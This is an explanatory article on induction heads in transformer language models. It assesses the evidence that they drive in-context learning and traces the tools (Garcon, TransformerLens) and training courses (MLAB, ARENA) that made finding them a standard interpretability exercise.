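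A constant difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens can hide a changing mechanism. A model's prediction of the 50th token keeps improving during training, so predicting the 500th token 0.4 nats better probably gets harder. New mechanisms might supply the extra improvement. For this reason, Olsson and colleagues consider the case for induction heads stronger at the phase change than at the end of training.

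The last reason is that the large models had few snapshots. A training step covered about a million tokens at this stage, so the snapshots nearest the phase change came at roughly 1.1, 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens, and in the two largest models the last of these came even later. For the large models, "at the same time" means little more than "between the same two or three snapshots". The coincidence is much more impressive in the small models, which had a snapshot about every 50 million tokens.

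### One training run per model

Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once. Training starts from random weights, and a second run can turn out differently, so we can't tell from one run how much of a result is luck. All the models trained on a given dataset also saw the same texts in the same order. The models trained only on books went through the phase change too, so a quirk in one dataset can't fully explain it.

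Later work has largely settled this worry as far as the heads themselves are concerned. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models with many different settings and found that two of them predict when induction heads form. These are the batch size B (how many texts the model sees per training step) and the context size C (how many tokens each text contains). The number of training tokens at which the heads appear is approximately

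tokens = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where T is a constant of about 570,000. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. For six combinations of settings they repeated the training from three random starts, and the heads appeared at nearly the same point each time.

This helps explain why Anthropic's small and large models changed at around the same time, since they had the same context size and initially saw about the same number of tokens per step. But the formula doesn't fit Anthropic's models exactly. With their settings, about 128 texts of 8,192 tokens per step, it gives a little under 0.4 billion tokens, well before the phase change in either of the paper's two accounts. Differences in the data or the learning-rate schedule might explain the mismatch.

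The result also makes the agreement across Anthropic's models a little less striking. If shared settings determine when the heads form, models that change at the same time don't independently confirm the finding. A better test would vary when the heads form and check whether in-context learning shifts with them. Aoyama and colleagues varied the timing, but they tracked the heads and the models' ability to repeat random sequences rather than the token-loss difference.

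### Smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues ran a version of this test as their second argument. They changed the attention mechanism to make induction heads easier to form, then checked whether in-context learning also came earlier.

The modified models blend each position's key with the key of the position before it, so a head can match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer:

new key at j = σ(α) × (key at j) + (1 − σ(α)) × (key at j − 1)

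Here j is a position in the text and α is a number that each head learns during training. The function σ converts α into a value between 0 and 1, which sets the balance between the two keys. Olsson and colleagues call the mixed keys "smeared" keys.

Take the sequence 7 K 2 9 7 again, and suppose a head has learned σ(α) = 0.2. The key at K is then one-fifth K's own key and four-fifths the key of the 7 before it. The query at the final 7 matches keys that contain a 7, so the head attends to K. The modification doesn't change the values, so the head still reads K at that position and copies it as the next token. This takes one layer instead of the usual two. The lower bound that Sanford and colleagues proved for one-layer transformers doesn't apply, because it assumes that each key depends only on its own token and position. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) describes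 a similar design that shifts the values as well as the keys, and proves that one head in one layer can then represent induction.

Olsson and colleagues expected that if induction heads were the main mechanism, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it sooner than usual. If induction heads were just one of several important mechanisms, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time.

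The one-layer model did go through the phase change, and the two-layer model went through it earlier than its control. The modification adds a single number per head, so the one-layer model needed only twelve extra parameters to gain an ability that one-layer models otherwise lack. (The main text mentions "two-layer and larger models", but according to the technical details they ran the experiment only at one and two layers.)

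The one-layer model's in-context learning jumped even though it had no layers to combine, which is good evidence against the idea that the phase change is really the point where models learn to combine layers. The experiment doesn't isolate induction heads perfectly, since smeared keys would help any head that benefits from knowing the previous token. But it is hard to think of another use for that information in a one-layer model that would produce such a large gain.

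The evidence rating is "Medium, Interventional" for small models and "Weak, Interventional" for large ones. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large increase in in-context learning. A larger model could have this mechanism and still get most of its in-context learning from something else.

### Removing heads from small models

The third argument comes from ablation. Olsson and colleagues removed one head at a time from a trained model and measured how the token-loss difference changed. They consider this by far their strongest argument for the models it covers.

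Removing a head can also change where later heads attend, because their attention patterns may depend on its output. To avoid this, the researchers ran the model twice. In the first run they saved every head's attention pattern. In the second they set one head's output to zero and made all the others use their saved patterns. This measures what the head contributes to the content that later heads move and to the final prediction, but not its effect on where they attend. So a previous-token head can look unimportant in these results even though the induction head depends on it, because the saved patterns already reflect its effect.

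In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change until the end of training. Theory also gives a reason to trust ablation in these models, because their output is essentially a sum of one term for each head and a term that depends only on the current token. All in-context learning therefore has to come from the heads, and removing a head while keeping the attention patterns fixed amounts to subtracting its contribution.

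The ablations also connect induction heads to the phase change more directly. For each model, Olsson and colleagues recorded how its losses on 10,000 tokens changed from the start of the phase change to the end. They compared that change with the effect of removing each head. Removing an induction head changed the losses in roughly the opposite direction, as if partly undoing the phase change.

Removing most of the other heads appeared to increase in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues attribute this to tokens that can be predicted either from general knowledge of language or from the earlier text. When a model loses some of that general knowledge, the earlier text has more left to contribute, and the gap between early and late tokens widens. This seems right, but it means that damaging a model can raise its token-loss difference, which is awkward for a measure of ability. In the six-layer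 attention-only model, removing one head that was not an induction head also had an effect like reversing the phase change. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one of the induction heads changed in-context learning in the opposite direction from the rest. Olsson and colleagues report both as open puzzles.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence that induction heads supply most in-context learning as "Strong, Causal" for small attention-only models but only "Medium, Causal" for small models with MLPs. With MLPs, the output is no longer a simple sum of the heads' contributions. Removing a head can change the inputs to an MLP and disrupt neurons that had little to do with the head's normal job. An MLP might also rely on two heads but work reasonably well with either one, so removing them one at a time would make both look unnecessary.

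One way around this last problem is to remove the other heads and test what a single head can do alone. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports such an experiment on small models trained on an artificial task. Heads with more induction-like attention did better when every other head in their layer was removed, and this pattern held across five random starts. The strongest heads could mostly solve the task alone. This supports the causal role of induction heads, though on a task that rewards induction by design.

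The large models have no rating because Olsson and colleagues didn't do the ablations on them. They explain that a bigger model has more heads to remove and each test takes more compute, so the total compute rises with the number of parameters to the power of about 1.33. Testing a model a thousand times larger would take roughly ten thousand times as much compute.

This is a good reason not to ablate every head at every snapshot, but a weaker one for skipping the finished model. The 13-billion-parameter model has 1,600 heads, so testing each on about 5 million tokens would mean processing around 8 billion tokens. The paper estimates that the phase change comes 1–2% of the way through training, which implies that large models trained on something like 250 billion tokens, and processing a token takes much less compute than training on it. Testing only the likely induction heads would have taken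 even less compute, and would have produced the most direct evidence about the models the broad claim mainly concerns.

### Heads that translate and match patterns

The fourth argument turns to the largest model. An induction head qualifies by copying random tokens, which seems far too simple to explain things like translation. Olsson and colleagues therefore looked for heads that passed the random-token tests and also did something more abstract, and they present three from the 13-billion-parameter model:

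| Head | Layer (of 40) | Copying score | Induction score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 (26 in the main text) | 0.69 | 0.94 |

As the standard description suggests, the literal copying head helps predict repeated names and phrases, such as "a small son" in the *Harry Potter* passage.

In the example for the translation head, the model read the same sentence about a temple in English, French and German. As it read a later version, the head attended to the words in the earlier versions that corresponded to what should come next. The head had to jump around because the three languages order their words differently. But its copying score was low, and it did not always directly raise the probability of the right word. The authors guess that later layers have to process its output first. If so, the head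 finds the right place in the text, but other parts of the model do some of the translating.

The study tested the pattern-matching head on a made-up task. Each line contained two words and a number that depended on the words' categories: a month and an animal gave 0, a month and a fruit 1, a color and an animal 2, and a color and a fruit 3. To predict the number after "January bird", the head attended mainly to an earlier line such as "April fish", rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word but pairs a color with an animal. Over a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the right places. With four equally common categories, a head that attended evenly to all the earlier lines would put about 25% of its attention there.

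The same heads copy both literally and more abstractly. Olsson and colleagues suggest that literal copying may be a special case of a more general operation, in which the head finds something similar to the current text and predicts something similar to what followed. For example, translating English into English is copying. Alternatively, a head may copy literally when it works directly on tokens, and more abstractly when earlier layers have given related words similar representations.

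The researchers rate these examples as "Plausibility" evidence, and only for large models. That is fair, because they picked the heads for being interesting. The examples show that an induction head can take part in abstract tasks, but not how many do, or whether the model would translate any worse without the translation head. Knocking out that head and testing the model's translations would have answered the second question.

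### The argument from the mechanism

The fifth argument is based on how induction heads work. As the text gets longer, an induction head has more earlier examples to copy from, so it should help more with predicting later tokens than earlier ones. If the heads work as described, they must contribute at least some of the token-loss difference.

In a small attention-only model, researchers can find the matching and copying operations in the weights, so this argument doesn't require observing the heads as the model runs. In the two-layer model that Anthropic had already reverse-engineered, there was also no obvious rival explanation for in-context learning. The only other candidates were heads that copy tokens without checking what came before them, and one-layer models have many of those but still show little in-context learning.

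Olsson and colleagues rate the argument "Strong, Mechanistic" for the claim that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning in small models, and "Medium, Mechanistic" in large ones. For the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning, they rate it "Weak, Mechanistic" in small attention-only models and give no rating for other models. They had published a full analysis of only one induction head, and they could not fully analyze induction heads in models with MLPs.

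Researchers at Redwood Research later tested how complete the standard account of the mechanism was. Their Alignment Forum post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, studies a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. If an explanation of a head is complete, any information it leaves out shouldn't matter. So they replaced that information with the equivalent from an unrelated text and measured how much of the head's benefit survived. They did this only at tokens where induction was likely to be useful. The model's loss there was 0.160 with the induction heads working normally and 0.213 when their output came from another text. The percentages below are shares of that 0.053 gap.

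| What the explanation includes | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The standard account: current token for queries and values, previous-token head for keys | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adding the average effect of every first-layer head | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also using the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
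| Also treating three first-layer heads as if they always attended to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The standard account recovered only about a third of the benefit. It was nearly right about what the heads copy but much less accurate about how they decide where to attend. The induction heads relied on several first-layer heads besides the previous-token head, and they compared more than one token of context. Once the explanation included these, it recovered most of the benefit. (A looser version, which left several of the first-layer heads completely unrestricted, reached 91%.)

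This result is compatible with Redwood's earlier comment on the 2022 paper, in which a simple description recovered about 65%. That test replaced only the attention pattern, while this one restricted where the information used to form the pattern could come from. The heads still carry out induction, so the argument that they contribute something still holds. But the comparison with reading source code looks too optimistic, because the usual interpretation of even a two-layer model leaves out most of what makes its induction heads useful.

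The Redwood researchers also asked some of the 2022 paper's authors to guess the result in advance. Their guesses were roughly right, so they evidently knew that the simple diagram was incomplete.

### From small models to large ones

The sixth argument is an extrapolation from small models to large ones. The evidence is good for small models and weaker for large ones, but the measurements look much the same in both. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads form early, in-context learning rises sharply at about the same time and by about the same amount, and the model's path through the space of predictions turns in a similar way. Olsson and colleagues ask where the change would happen if large models used a different mechanism, and why none of the measurements show it.

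One possible answer is that the measurements may easily miss a new mechanism. The token-loss difference is almost the same for a two-layer model as for the largest one, which can do far more from a prompt. Olsson and colleagues also compared other positions in the text, using the loss at the very last token, and again found only small differences between models. So the choice of the 50th and 500th tokens doesn't explain the small differences. More likely, an average over ordinary text gives little weight to the kinds of task that set large models apart.

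The authors' leading alternative explanation is that other kinds of head also rely on the output of earlier ones. Far more such combinations are possible in large models, since the 13-billion-parameter model has 1,600 heads and a small two-layer model has 24. If all these combinations became possible during the phase change, induction heads might account for most of the improvement in small models, while the other combinations together contributed more in large ones. The smeared-key experiment can't rule this out, because it used models with at most two layers.

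Olsson and colleagues rate this argument as "Analogy". They note that large models often behave very differently from small ones, and that whether to extrapolate from small to large is a matter of judgment.

### How the ratings add up

The paper combines the six arguments in a summary of its evidence. Each entry gives the rating of the strongest argument available:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
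| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, Causal | Strong, Causal | Medium, Correlational & Mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most in-context learning | Strong, Causal | Medium, Causal | Medium, Correlational |

The evidence weakens from left to right because ablation, the best method, gives the clearest results in attention-only models, is harder to interpret in models with MLPs, and was not done on the large models. The broad claim depends on the bottom right entry, where only one of the six arguments, the phase change, is rated "Medium". The smeared keys are rated "Weak", the example heads "Plausibility", and the extrapolation "Analogy".

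"Medium" seems slightly generous for that entry. It relies on two changes happening together in six models, each trained once, with only a couple of snapshots near the event. The other arguments make it more believable that induction heads do a lot in large models, but none measures how much. The "Strong" rating for small attention-only models looks deserved, at least for the token-loss difference. Removing the heads from those models eliminates nearly all the in-context learning, and giving a one-layer model an easy way to form them produces in-context learning.

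## How did open software make induction heads easy to find?

Olsson and colleagues collected their data with Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool. Readers could explore the paper's interactive diagrams but could not inspect the models or rerun the experiments on them. By early 2023, people could use a free library to run the simplest of those experiments, finding an induction head, with a few lines of code.

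### The private precursor

*Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains why Anthropic needed the tool. A researcher can load a small model into a notebook and attach hooks, functions that run in the middle of the model's computation. Hooks can read or change the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. But Anthropic's larger models did not fit on one graphics processor, and some did not fit on one computer, so this method did not work for them.

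Garcon ran the model on a server that researchers could reach from their notebooks. It named many points inside the model, and researchers could attach a function to any of them. The function received the activations at that point and could save them or return altered ones for the model to use. For example, setting a component's activations to zero ablates it. Because the function ran on the server, it could also reduce a huge amount of data before sending anything back. To find the text that most strongly activates a neuron, a researcher could run millions of examples through the model and keep only the top ten.

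The tool was only about 1,000 lines of code, though it relied heavily on Anthropic's other software. The company's researchers used it for "essentially all" of their interpretability work, even on models small enough to study without it. They did so partly because they got their first plot sooner when a server was already running.

Elhage and colleagues published the design, but they warned that the implementation was closely tied to Anthropic's systems and invited other laboratories to get in touch. That offer was useful to companies with spare engineers but not much help to students. Outsiders could still do some of the work, but they had to assemble their own tools first. Tom Lieberum, for example, had found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

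### From EasyTransformer to TransformerLens

Neel Nanda, a core contributor to the 2022 paper, ran into the same problem after leaving Anthropic to do independent research. In the README for TransformerLens, Nanda recalls getting "extremely frustrated" with the open-source tools, because there was excellent software for using or training language models but very little for working out what happened inside them. Nanda wrote the library to fill that gap and first called it EasyTransformer. Researchers at Redwood used that early version for *Interpretability in the Wild*, their study of how GPT-2 small picks the right name in a sentence.

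The library later became TransformerLens. Nanda, a former Anthropic employee, credits Garcon with inspiring its core features, and thanks Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah for showing how much good infrastructure speeds up exploratory research. Anthropic's code did not reach the public, but Nanda's library made the company's way of working publicly available.

TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* introduces the main operations using GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The first operation, loading, takes one line of code, which downloads the model and puts it into a standard form where every activation has a predictable name.

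The second is caching. A single command runs the model on a text and saves all its activations. For a text of 33 tokens, one layer's saved attention patterns form twelve 33-by-33 grids, one per head. Each row shows how a token divides its attention among itself and the tokens before it. Garcon's designers had decided against saving everything by default, because a large model produces too much data. Saving everything is practical on GPT-2 small, and a beginner doesn't have to decide in advance what to look at.

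The third operation is the hook, which works much as it did in Garcon. In one example, the notebook uses a hook to set the values of a single first-layer head to zero, and the model's loss on a 33-token sentence rises from 4.00 to 5.45. (The text calls it head 7, but the code removes head 8.) A hook stays attached until something removes it, so if an error interrupts an experiment, the next one may run on a model that is still missing a head.

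### How to score a head

The notebook uses induction heads to show how hooks can read activations without changing them. It generates 50 random tokens, repeats them once, and plots the model's average loss at each position. The loss is high in the first half, because random tokens can't be predicted, and drops sharply once the repetition starts. This shows that some part of the model continues repeated sequences. To find which heads have the induction attention pattern, the notebook calculates an induction score for each one.

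The calculation relies on the fact that, in a sequence of length L repeated once, every token in the second copy has an identical token exactly L positions earlier. The token that followed the earlier one is therefore L − 1 positions back. In outline, with positions numbered from 1:

```
sequence = L random tokens
text     = sequence + sequence
run the model on text, saving the attention patterns

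for each head:
    A = the head's attention pattern
    score = average of A[p, p - (L - 1)]
            for p = L + 1, ..., 2L
```

Here A[p, q] is the share of its attention that the head gives to position q when it is at position p. As a formula, this is

score = (1/L) × Σ A[L + i, i + 1], summed over i = 1 to L

For L = 4 and the text 7 K 2 9 7 K 2 9, the figures below compare a made-up induction head with a head that attends equally to every position available to it.

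| Current position | Position L − 1 back | Induction head | Even attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (7) | 2 (K) | 0.90 | 1/5 |
| 6 (K) | 3 (2) | 0.80 | 1/6 |
| 7 (2) | 4 (9) | 0.70 | 1/7 |
| 8 (9) | 5 (7) | 0.80 | 1/8 |
| Average | | 0.80 | 0.16 |

A score of 0.16 here reflects only how short the text is and isn't a sign of induction. With L = 50, evenly spread attention scores about 0.014, which leaves a much larger gap between chance and a real pattern. A pure previous-token head scores zero. A head that always attends to the earlier copy of the current token also scores zero, because that copy is one position too far back.

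In the notebook, head 5 in layer 5 of GPT-2 small scores extremely highly. Numbering starts from zero, so this is the sixth head in the sixth layer. Little more than the model's name has to change for the same code to run on DistilGPT-2, which has half as many layers.

The notebook's code mistakenly averages L + 1 entries instead of L, because it includes the last token of the first copy, where nothing has repeated yet. The extra entry is that token's attention to the first token. Many heads attend to the first token when they have nothing to match, as *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* also notes. A head that always does this would score about 0.02 instead of zero, which is too little to confuse anyone looking for scores near 1.

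Working code is useful partly because it is easy to get the target backwards when describing it in words. In September 2022, Olsson and colleagues changed their written definition from saying that the head attends to earlier tokens "preceded by the current token" to saying that those tokens are "followed by" the current one, which reverses the order in their own examples. Someone who implemented the revised sentence literally would check the wrong tokens, whereas "L − 1 positions back" is unambiguous.

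Scores from different versions of the test are not directly comparable. The 2022 study used four copies of a 25-token sequence, so tokens in the later copies had several correct targets. The notebook's sequence has only one correct target for each token.

### What the score leaves open

A high score shows that a head attends to the right place when random text repeats, and averaging over many sequences makes luck an unlikely explanation. This is good evidence of a behaviour, and it takes seconds to collect.

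The notebook's score covers only half of the 2022 definition because it does not measure whether the head makes the attended token more likely. The puzzling heads in the 2022 study that made that token less likely would also score highly.

There is also no natural cut-off score for counting a head as an induction head. Olsson and colleagues found that the scores separated heads more sharply in small models than in large ones. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used TransformerLens to score the heads of 12 models, averaging over 1,000 random sequences, and took the top 2% of heads in each model as a representative set. That is one of the 48 heads in their smallest model and about 20 in a model with 1,024. This cut-off is convenient for comparing models, but it would select some heads even in a model that had no induction heads.

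Finding out how a head produces the pattern takes more work. In a LessWrong tutorial from the winter of 2022–23, StefanHex used TransformerLens to apply activation patching to the prompt "Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex", which a model should continue with "Hart". StefanHex ran the model on a version with the surname "Carroll", saved the activations, and pasted some of them into a run on the original prompt. Replacing the residual stream at "Hart" after layer 6 of GPT-2 made the model prefer "Carroll", which showed that this position still held the surname after that layer.

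StefanHex repeated this at every layer and position, changing each first name in turn, which showed how the information moved through the network. In GPT-2 it moved gradually over several layers. The steps were much clearer in a two-layer model supplied with the library. In the first layer, information about the first "Alex" moved to the position of "Hart", and in the second layer the surname moved to the final position.

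Patching individual heads pointed to the standard induction circuit, in which a first-layer head attends to the previous token and a second-layer head attends to "Hart". But another first-layer head, which attended from the second "Alex" to the first, also affected the answer. StefanHex suspected that it belonged to a second version of the circuit that passes along the position of the earlier match, but left testing this for later. An induction score would not have distinguished the two routes, because both end with the same attention pattern. It also would not show how much of a head's benefit the standard circuit explains, which was only about a third in Redwood's tests.

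The score also doesn't measure how much a head contributes to in-context learning. Measuring that requires an ablation, and researchers such as Yin and Steinhardt use induction scores to choose which heads to remove.

### Repeating more of the original work

TransformerLens also let people repeat other parts of the Anthropic papers. Nanda, inspired by the 2021 paper, trained 12 tiny language models for the library, with one to four layers each. Four have only attention heads, and the other eight also have MLPs. A student can check whether induction heads need a second layer by scoring a one-layer model, then changing one character in the model's name to load and score the two-layer version.

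Each of these models comes with about 200 checkpoints, copies saved during training, so users can watch induction heads form. The library can also load versions of GPT-2 small and medium that Stanford researchers trained from five random starts, with 600 checkpoints per model. These are useful to anyone worried that the 2022 study trained each of its models only once.

The gallery of user-contributed examples in the TransformerLens documentation includes Connor Kissane's public notebook *Induction Heads Phase Change Replication*, described there as a partial replication of the 2022 paper. The phase change is more direct evidence for the broad claim than the existence of the heads, but replicating it only strengthens the evidence for a correlation.

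Early versions of TransformerLens were less helpful for large models. According to the demo notebook, models above roughly 7 billion parameters should be split across several processors, which the library could not yet do. Anthropic had built Garcon to work with large models, and TransformerLens gave the public Garcon's convenience but not its scale. The 2022 paper had not included ablations of large models, and the new tool made it easiest to keep studying small ones.

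### The library in 2026

For most of its history, TransformerLens rebuilt every model in its own code, so an analysis written for one model would usually run on another. But this made more work for the maintainers. According to TransformerLens' *Getting Started* page, the code was hard to read because a single implementation had to cover many slightly different models, and each new type of model required more rebuilding.

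In February 2026, Jonah Larson, a software engineer, took over as main maintainer of TransformerLens from Bryce Meyer, who designed much of version 3.0. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) calls adding new models the biggest difficulty with the older versions. Support for new models had fallen behind the field, and users kept requesting specific ones. Any difference between the library's copy of a model and the original could also introduce errors.

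Version 3, released on 17 April 2026, replaces this design with TransformerBridge, which adds hooks around the original model from Hugging Face, the main public source of open models. Each type of model needs only an adapter that maps its parts to standard names. The older interface, HookedTransformer, still works, but the maintainers have deprecated it and plan to remove it in the next major version.

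An old notebook for finding induction heads needs very few changes to work with the new version of TransformerLens. According to the migration guide, the commands for caching and running hooks work as before, and only the loading step is different. The new version leaves the model's weights as they are, while the old one rearranged them to make some analyses simpler. In GPT-2 the rearrangement did not affect the attention patterns, so the induction scores should be the same apart from rounding.

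Version 2 of TransformerLens could load about 200 models, by Meyer's count on Manifund's *TransformerLens Bridge Funding* page, where the project raised money in 2025. Version 3 was released with support for about 9,000 models of 48 types, but "support" does not always mean that someone has tested the model itself. Commit messages in GitCode's *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, a mirror of the project's code, describe a batch of new adapters that a maintainer wrote with Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models. Several were checked only on tiny versions of the models, some with random weights, and the full-sized models still needed testing on bigger hardware.

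Open Skill Index's *transformer-lens* guide suggests several alternatives to TransformerLens. For models too large to run locally, it suggests nnsight with NDIF, a remote computing service, which is close to what Garcon did for Anthropic's staff. It suggests pyvene for experiments that change a model's activations, and SAELens for sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into more interpretable parts. The guide also recommends other tools for models that are not transformers, but TransformerLens now has experimental support for one such family, Mamba. *The Residual Stream*, the blog of the interpretability tools website Neuronpedia, advertises another new option called interp-engine.

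### Does the tool decide what people study?

A library that makes some experiments very easy to run could well draw researchers towards them, and TransformerLens is popular enough to have this effect. A commenter on the Manifund page counted more than 500 public code repositories that depended on it, and Callum McDougall called it invaluable in creating ARENA, a training course in AI safety research.

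Some published work does use models and methods that the library makes easy to use. The library's gallery includes a study of how a four-layer attention-only model completes Python documentation, and the library supplies a model of this kind, trained partly on Python code. Yin and Steinhardt calculated their induction scores on repeated sequences of 50 tokens, the same length as in the demo notebook. The backlog of requests that Larson describes is stronger evidence, because people were waiting to study models that the library could not load.

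The same backlog also suggests that the library did not determine what people wanted to study. In other gallery entries, researchers adapted it to study a model trained to play the board game Othello, and decision transformers, which choose actions instead of predicting text. Researchers also had good reasons to choose small, well-known models whatever software they used, because these models take little compute to run and earlier results are available for comparison. Lieberum, for example, chose GPT-2 before TransformerLens was available.

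## How did finding induction heads become a standard first exercise?

Anthropic's researchers wrote the earliest exercises on induction heads. They posted problems on the Transformer Circuits Thread to accompany the 2021 paper, asking readers to write out an attention head's weights by hand so that the head carries out a given algorithm, such as induction. The researchers had found that working down to individual weights kept them from skipping over things they didn't understand.

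A reader who solves that problem shows that a transformer could contain an induction head. Later courses changed the task to finding one in a trained model, which shows that training produces them.

### From a private bootcamp to a public course

In January 2022 Redwood Research ran MLAB, a three-week bootcamp that taught machine learning to people interested in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. The organizers expected to invite about 20 people, according to Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure's *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*. They ended up with 28, according to Redwood's call for the next run, *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment*. Redwood later hired three of the participants and three of the teaching assistants.

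Buck Shlegeris, who designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, had participants implement many small things instead of reading papers or trying to replicate whole papers. Shlegeris thought people learned much faster this way because they found out sooner whether they had got something right. For the second run, in August 2022, Redwood Research planned about 40 places and more systematic teaching on transformer interpretability, which its staff had been researching since the first run. Redwood has no plans for a third run and shares the curriculum only on request.

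Jacob Hilton's Deep Learning Curriculum, a free self-study course, gave the exercise a form that anyone could attempt. At the end of *Chapter 8*, on interpretability, the reader can either train a small network to recognize handwritten digits and work out how it does so, or "find the induction heads in GPT-2". Hilton suggests the second for people who want to prioritize transformers. The only recommended reading is the introduction to Distill's Circuits thread, and both induction-heads papers are optional.

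Neel Nanda did more than anyone else to make finding induction heads an early exercise. When AXRP interviewed him in February 2023, he was working independently and producing resources to help build the field, including a series of videos in which he read through papers and commented on them. In one, *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, he discusses the 2022 paper with Charles Frye, who taught at the machine learning course Full Stack Deep Learning. They got only partway through the paper and planned a more technical second part. Nanda thought such videos were far more useful for the effort they took than writing papers.

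In his getting-started guide, from around the same time, Nanda advised newcomers to learn some general machine learning, then study transformers closely, then work through Callum McDougall's tutorial on TransformerLens and induction heads. They could move on once they understood about 80% of the solutions. Reading widely in the field was one of several options after that. Nanda's guide made the exercise a standard step for newcomers, whereas in Hilton's curriculum it had been one of two alternatives at the end of a chapter.

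The TransformerLens demo notebook recommends McDougall's tutorial to readers who want a gentler introduction. StefanHex's tutorial from that winter, *How to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines*, begins its first analysis of a model's behaviour by finding induction heads.

McDougall also founded ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator. McDougall and O'Rourke (2023) explain in *ARENA 2.0* that the program's curriculum combined Hilton's course, MLAB and feedback from ARENA's first run. Much of the interpretability chapter came from Nanda's open-source material. Unlike MLAB, ARENA put its exercises online, and people following other courses began to use them. In the blog post *Find the induction heads in GPT-2*, a learner working through Hilton's curriculum reports finishing the exercise in about eight hours, most of them spent on ARENA's material.

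### What learners have to do

ARENA's second run, in May and June 2023, included eight days on transformers and mechanistic interpretability. In the four compulsory days, participants built and trained transformers and learned the basics of interpretability, including TransformerLens and induction heads. They could spend the other four days on whatever interested them, such as the circuit GPT-2 small uses to pick the right name in a sentence, or models trained to classify strings of brackets. Induction heads were therefore the one well-known circuit that everyone had to study.

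By January 2026, ARENA had shortened the chapter to five days. It listed induction heads among that week's topics, after TransformerLens and before the name-picking circuit. ARENA afterwards made its largest expansion of the curriculum so far and moved its exercises to a new website. The additions to the interpretability week included activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about a model's activations, and attribution graphs, which trace how a model's internal features lead to its output.

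ARENA still listed induction heads among the topics for its eighth run, in May and June 2026. It does not say which of that week's topics were compulsory. Some participants reported that they or others had got through only about half of the material, but they would still have reached induction heads if they took the topics in the order ARENA lists them.

ARENA has kept the exercise despite some doubts about how much interpretability the course should teach. In 2023, McDougall and O'Rourke thought interpretability took up too much of the course, and they planned to cover other kinds of safety research in equal depth. ARENA has since added a week on evaluating language models and a chapter on alignment science. One participant in 2026 asked whether the course should cut back on mechanistic interpretability because the industry's priorities were changing.

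### The exercise, stage by stage

ARENA's exercise uses a two-layer model with no MLPs. *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, an unofficial guide to it, describes the work as climbing an evidence ladder. Students look for clues in the attention patterns, then use attribution to see what each head contributes, and finally examine the weights to find the mechanism.

The learner looks at attention patterns by plotting each head's attention as a grid, with a row for each current position and a column for each position it might attend to. On ordinary text, a head that attends to the current token shows up as a line along the main diagonal, and a previous-token head as a line just below it. A head that attends to the first token shows up as a filled left-hand column. The learner may already have found the previous-token head, which is half of the induction circuit, but has not yet seen a head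 continue a pattern.

Then the learner tries the repeated random sequence from the TransformerLens notebook. Another unofficial companion, arena-in-12-weeks' *Opening the box*, also uses 50 tokens. In the grids of some second-layer heads, a new stripe appears 49 columns to the left of the main diagonal, where an induction head should attend. Loss drops on the second copy, which supports part of the narrow claim, that the model continues repeated sequences. The stripe suggests which heads are responsible, but a head can attend to a token without doing anything useful with it.

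**Detecting the heads.** Next, the learner writes code that recognizes these patterns automatically. All the diagonal ones can use the same calculation:

D(k) = average of A[p, p − k] over the relevant positions p

Here A is the head's attention pattern, as in the induction score. A high D(0) indicates a head that attends to the current token, and a high D(1) indicates a previous-token head. The induction score is D(L − 1), averaged over the second copy.

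Finding an induction head supports the claim that such heads exist, at least in this model. Under the narrow claim, they also recur across transformers, and a learner can test that only by checking more models. Hilton's exercise adds a harder case, since even the smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, as well as MLPs.

In a model without MLPs, the output is essentially a sum of one term for each head and one for the current token, or 25 terms for two layers of 12 heads. The learner can calculate how much each term raises or lowers the score of the correct next token. On the second copy of a random sequence, most of the increase in that score should come from the induction heads.

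This calculation assigns little credit to the previous-token head, because that head works mainly by changing where the induction heads attend. Ablation can reveal this dependence if the attention patterns are free to change. The learner sets a head's output to zero, runs the model again and measures the loss on the second copy. Without the previous-token head, the induction heads have no previous-token information to match, so the loss should rise even though the induction heads are intact.

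This stage tests whether induction heads cause the model to continue repeated sequences, the most important part of the narrow claim. The test text is random, so the model can benefit from earlier text only by copying it. In ordinary text, it can also pick up the subject, the language or the writer's style. A learner who sees one or two ablations remove most of the model's improvement might therefore be wrong to conclude that the broad claim is true as well. Testing that claim would require removing the heads from a large model, then measuring its token-loss difference on ordinary text or its few-shot accuracy.

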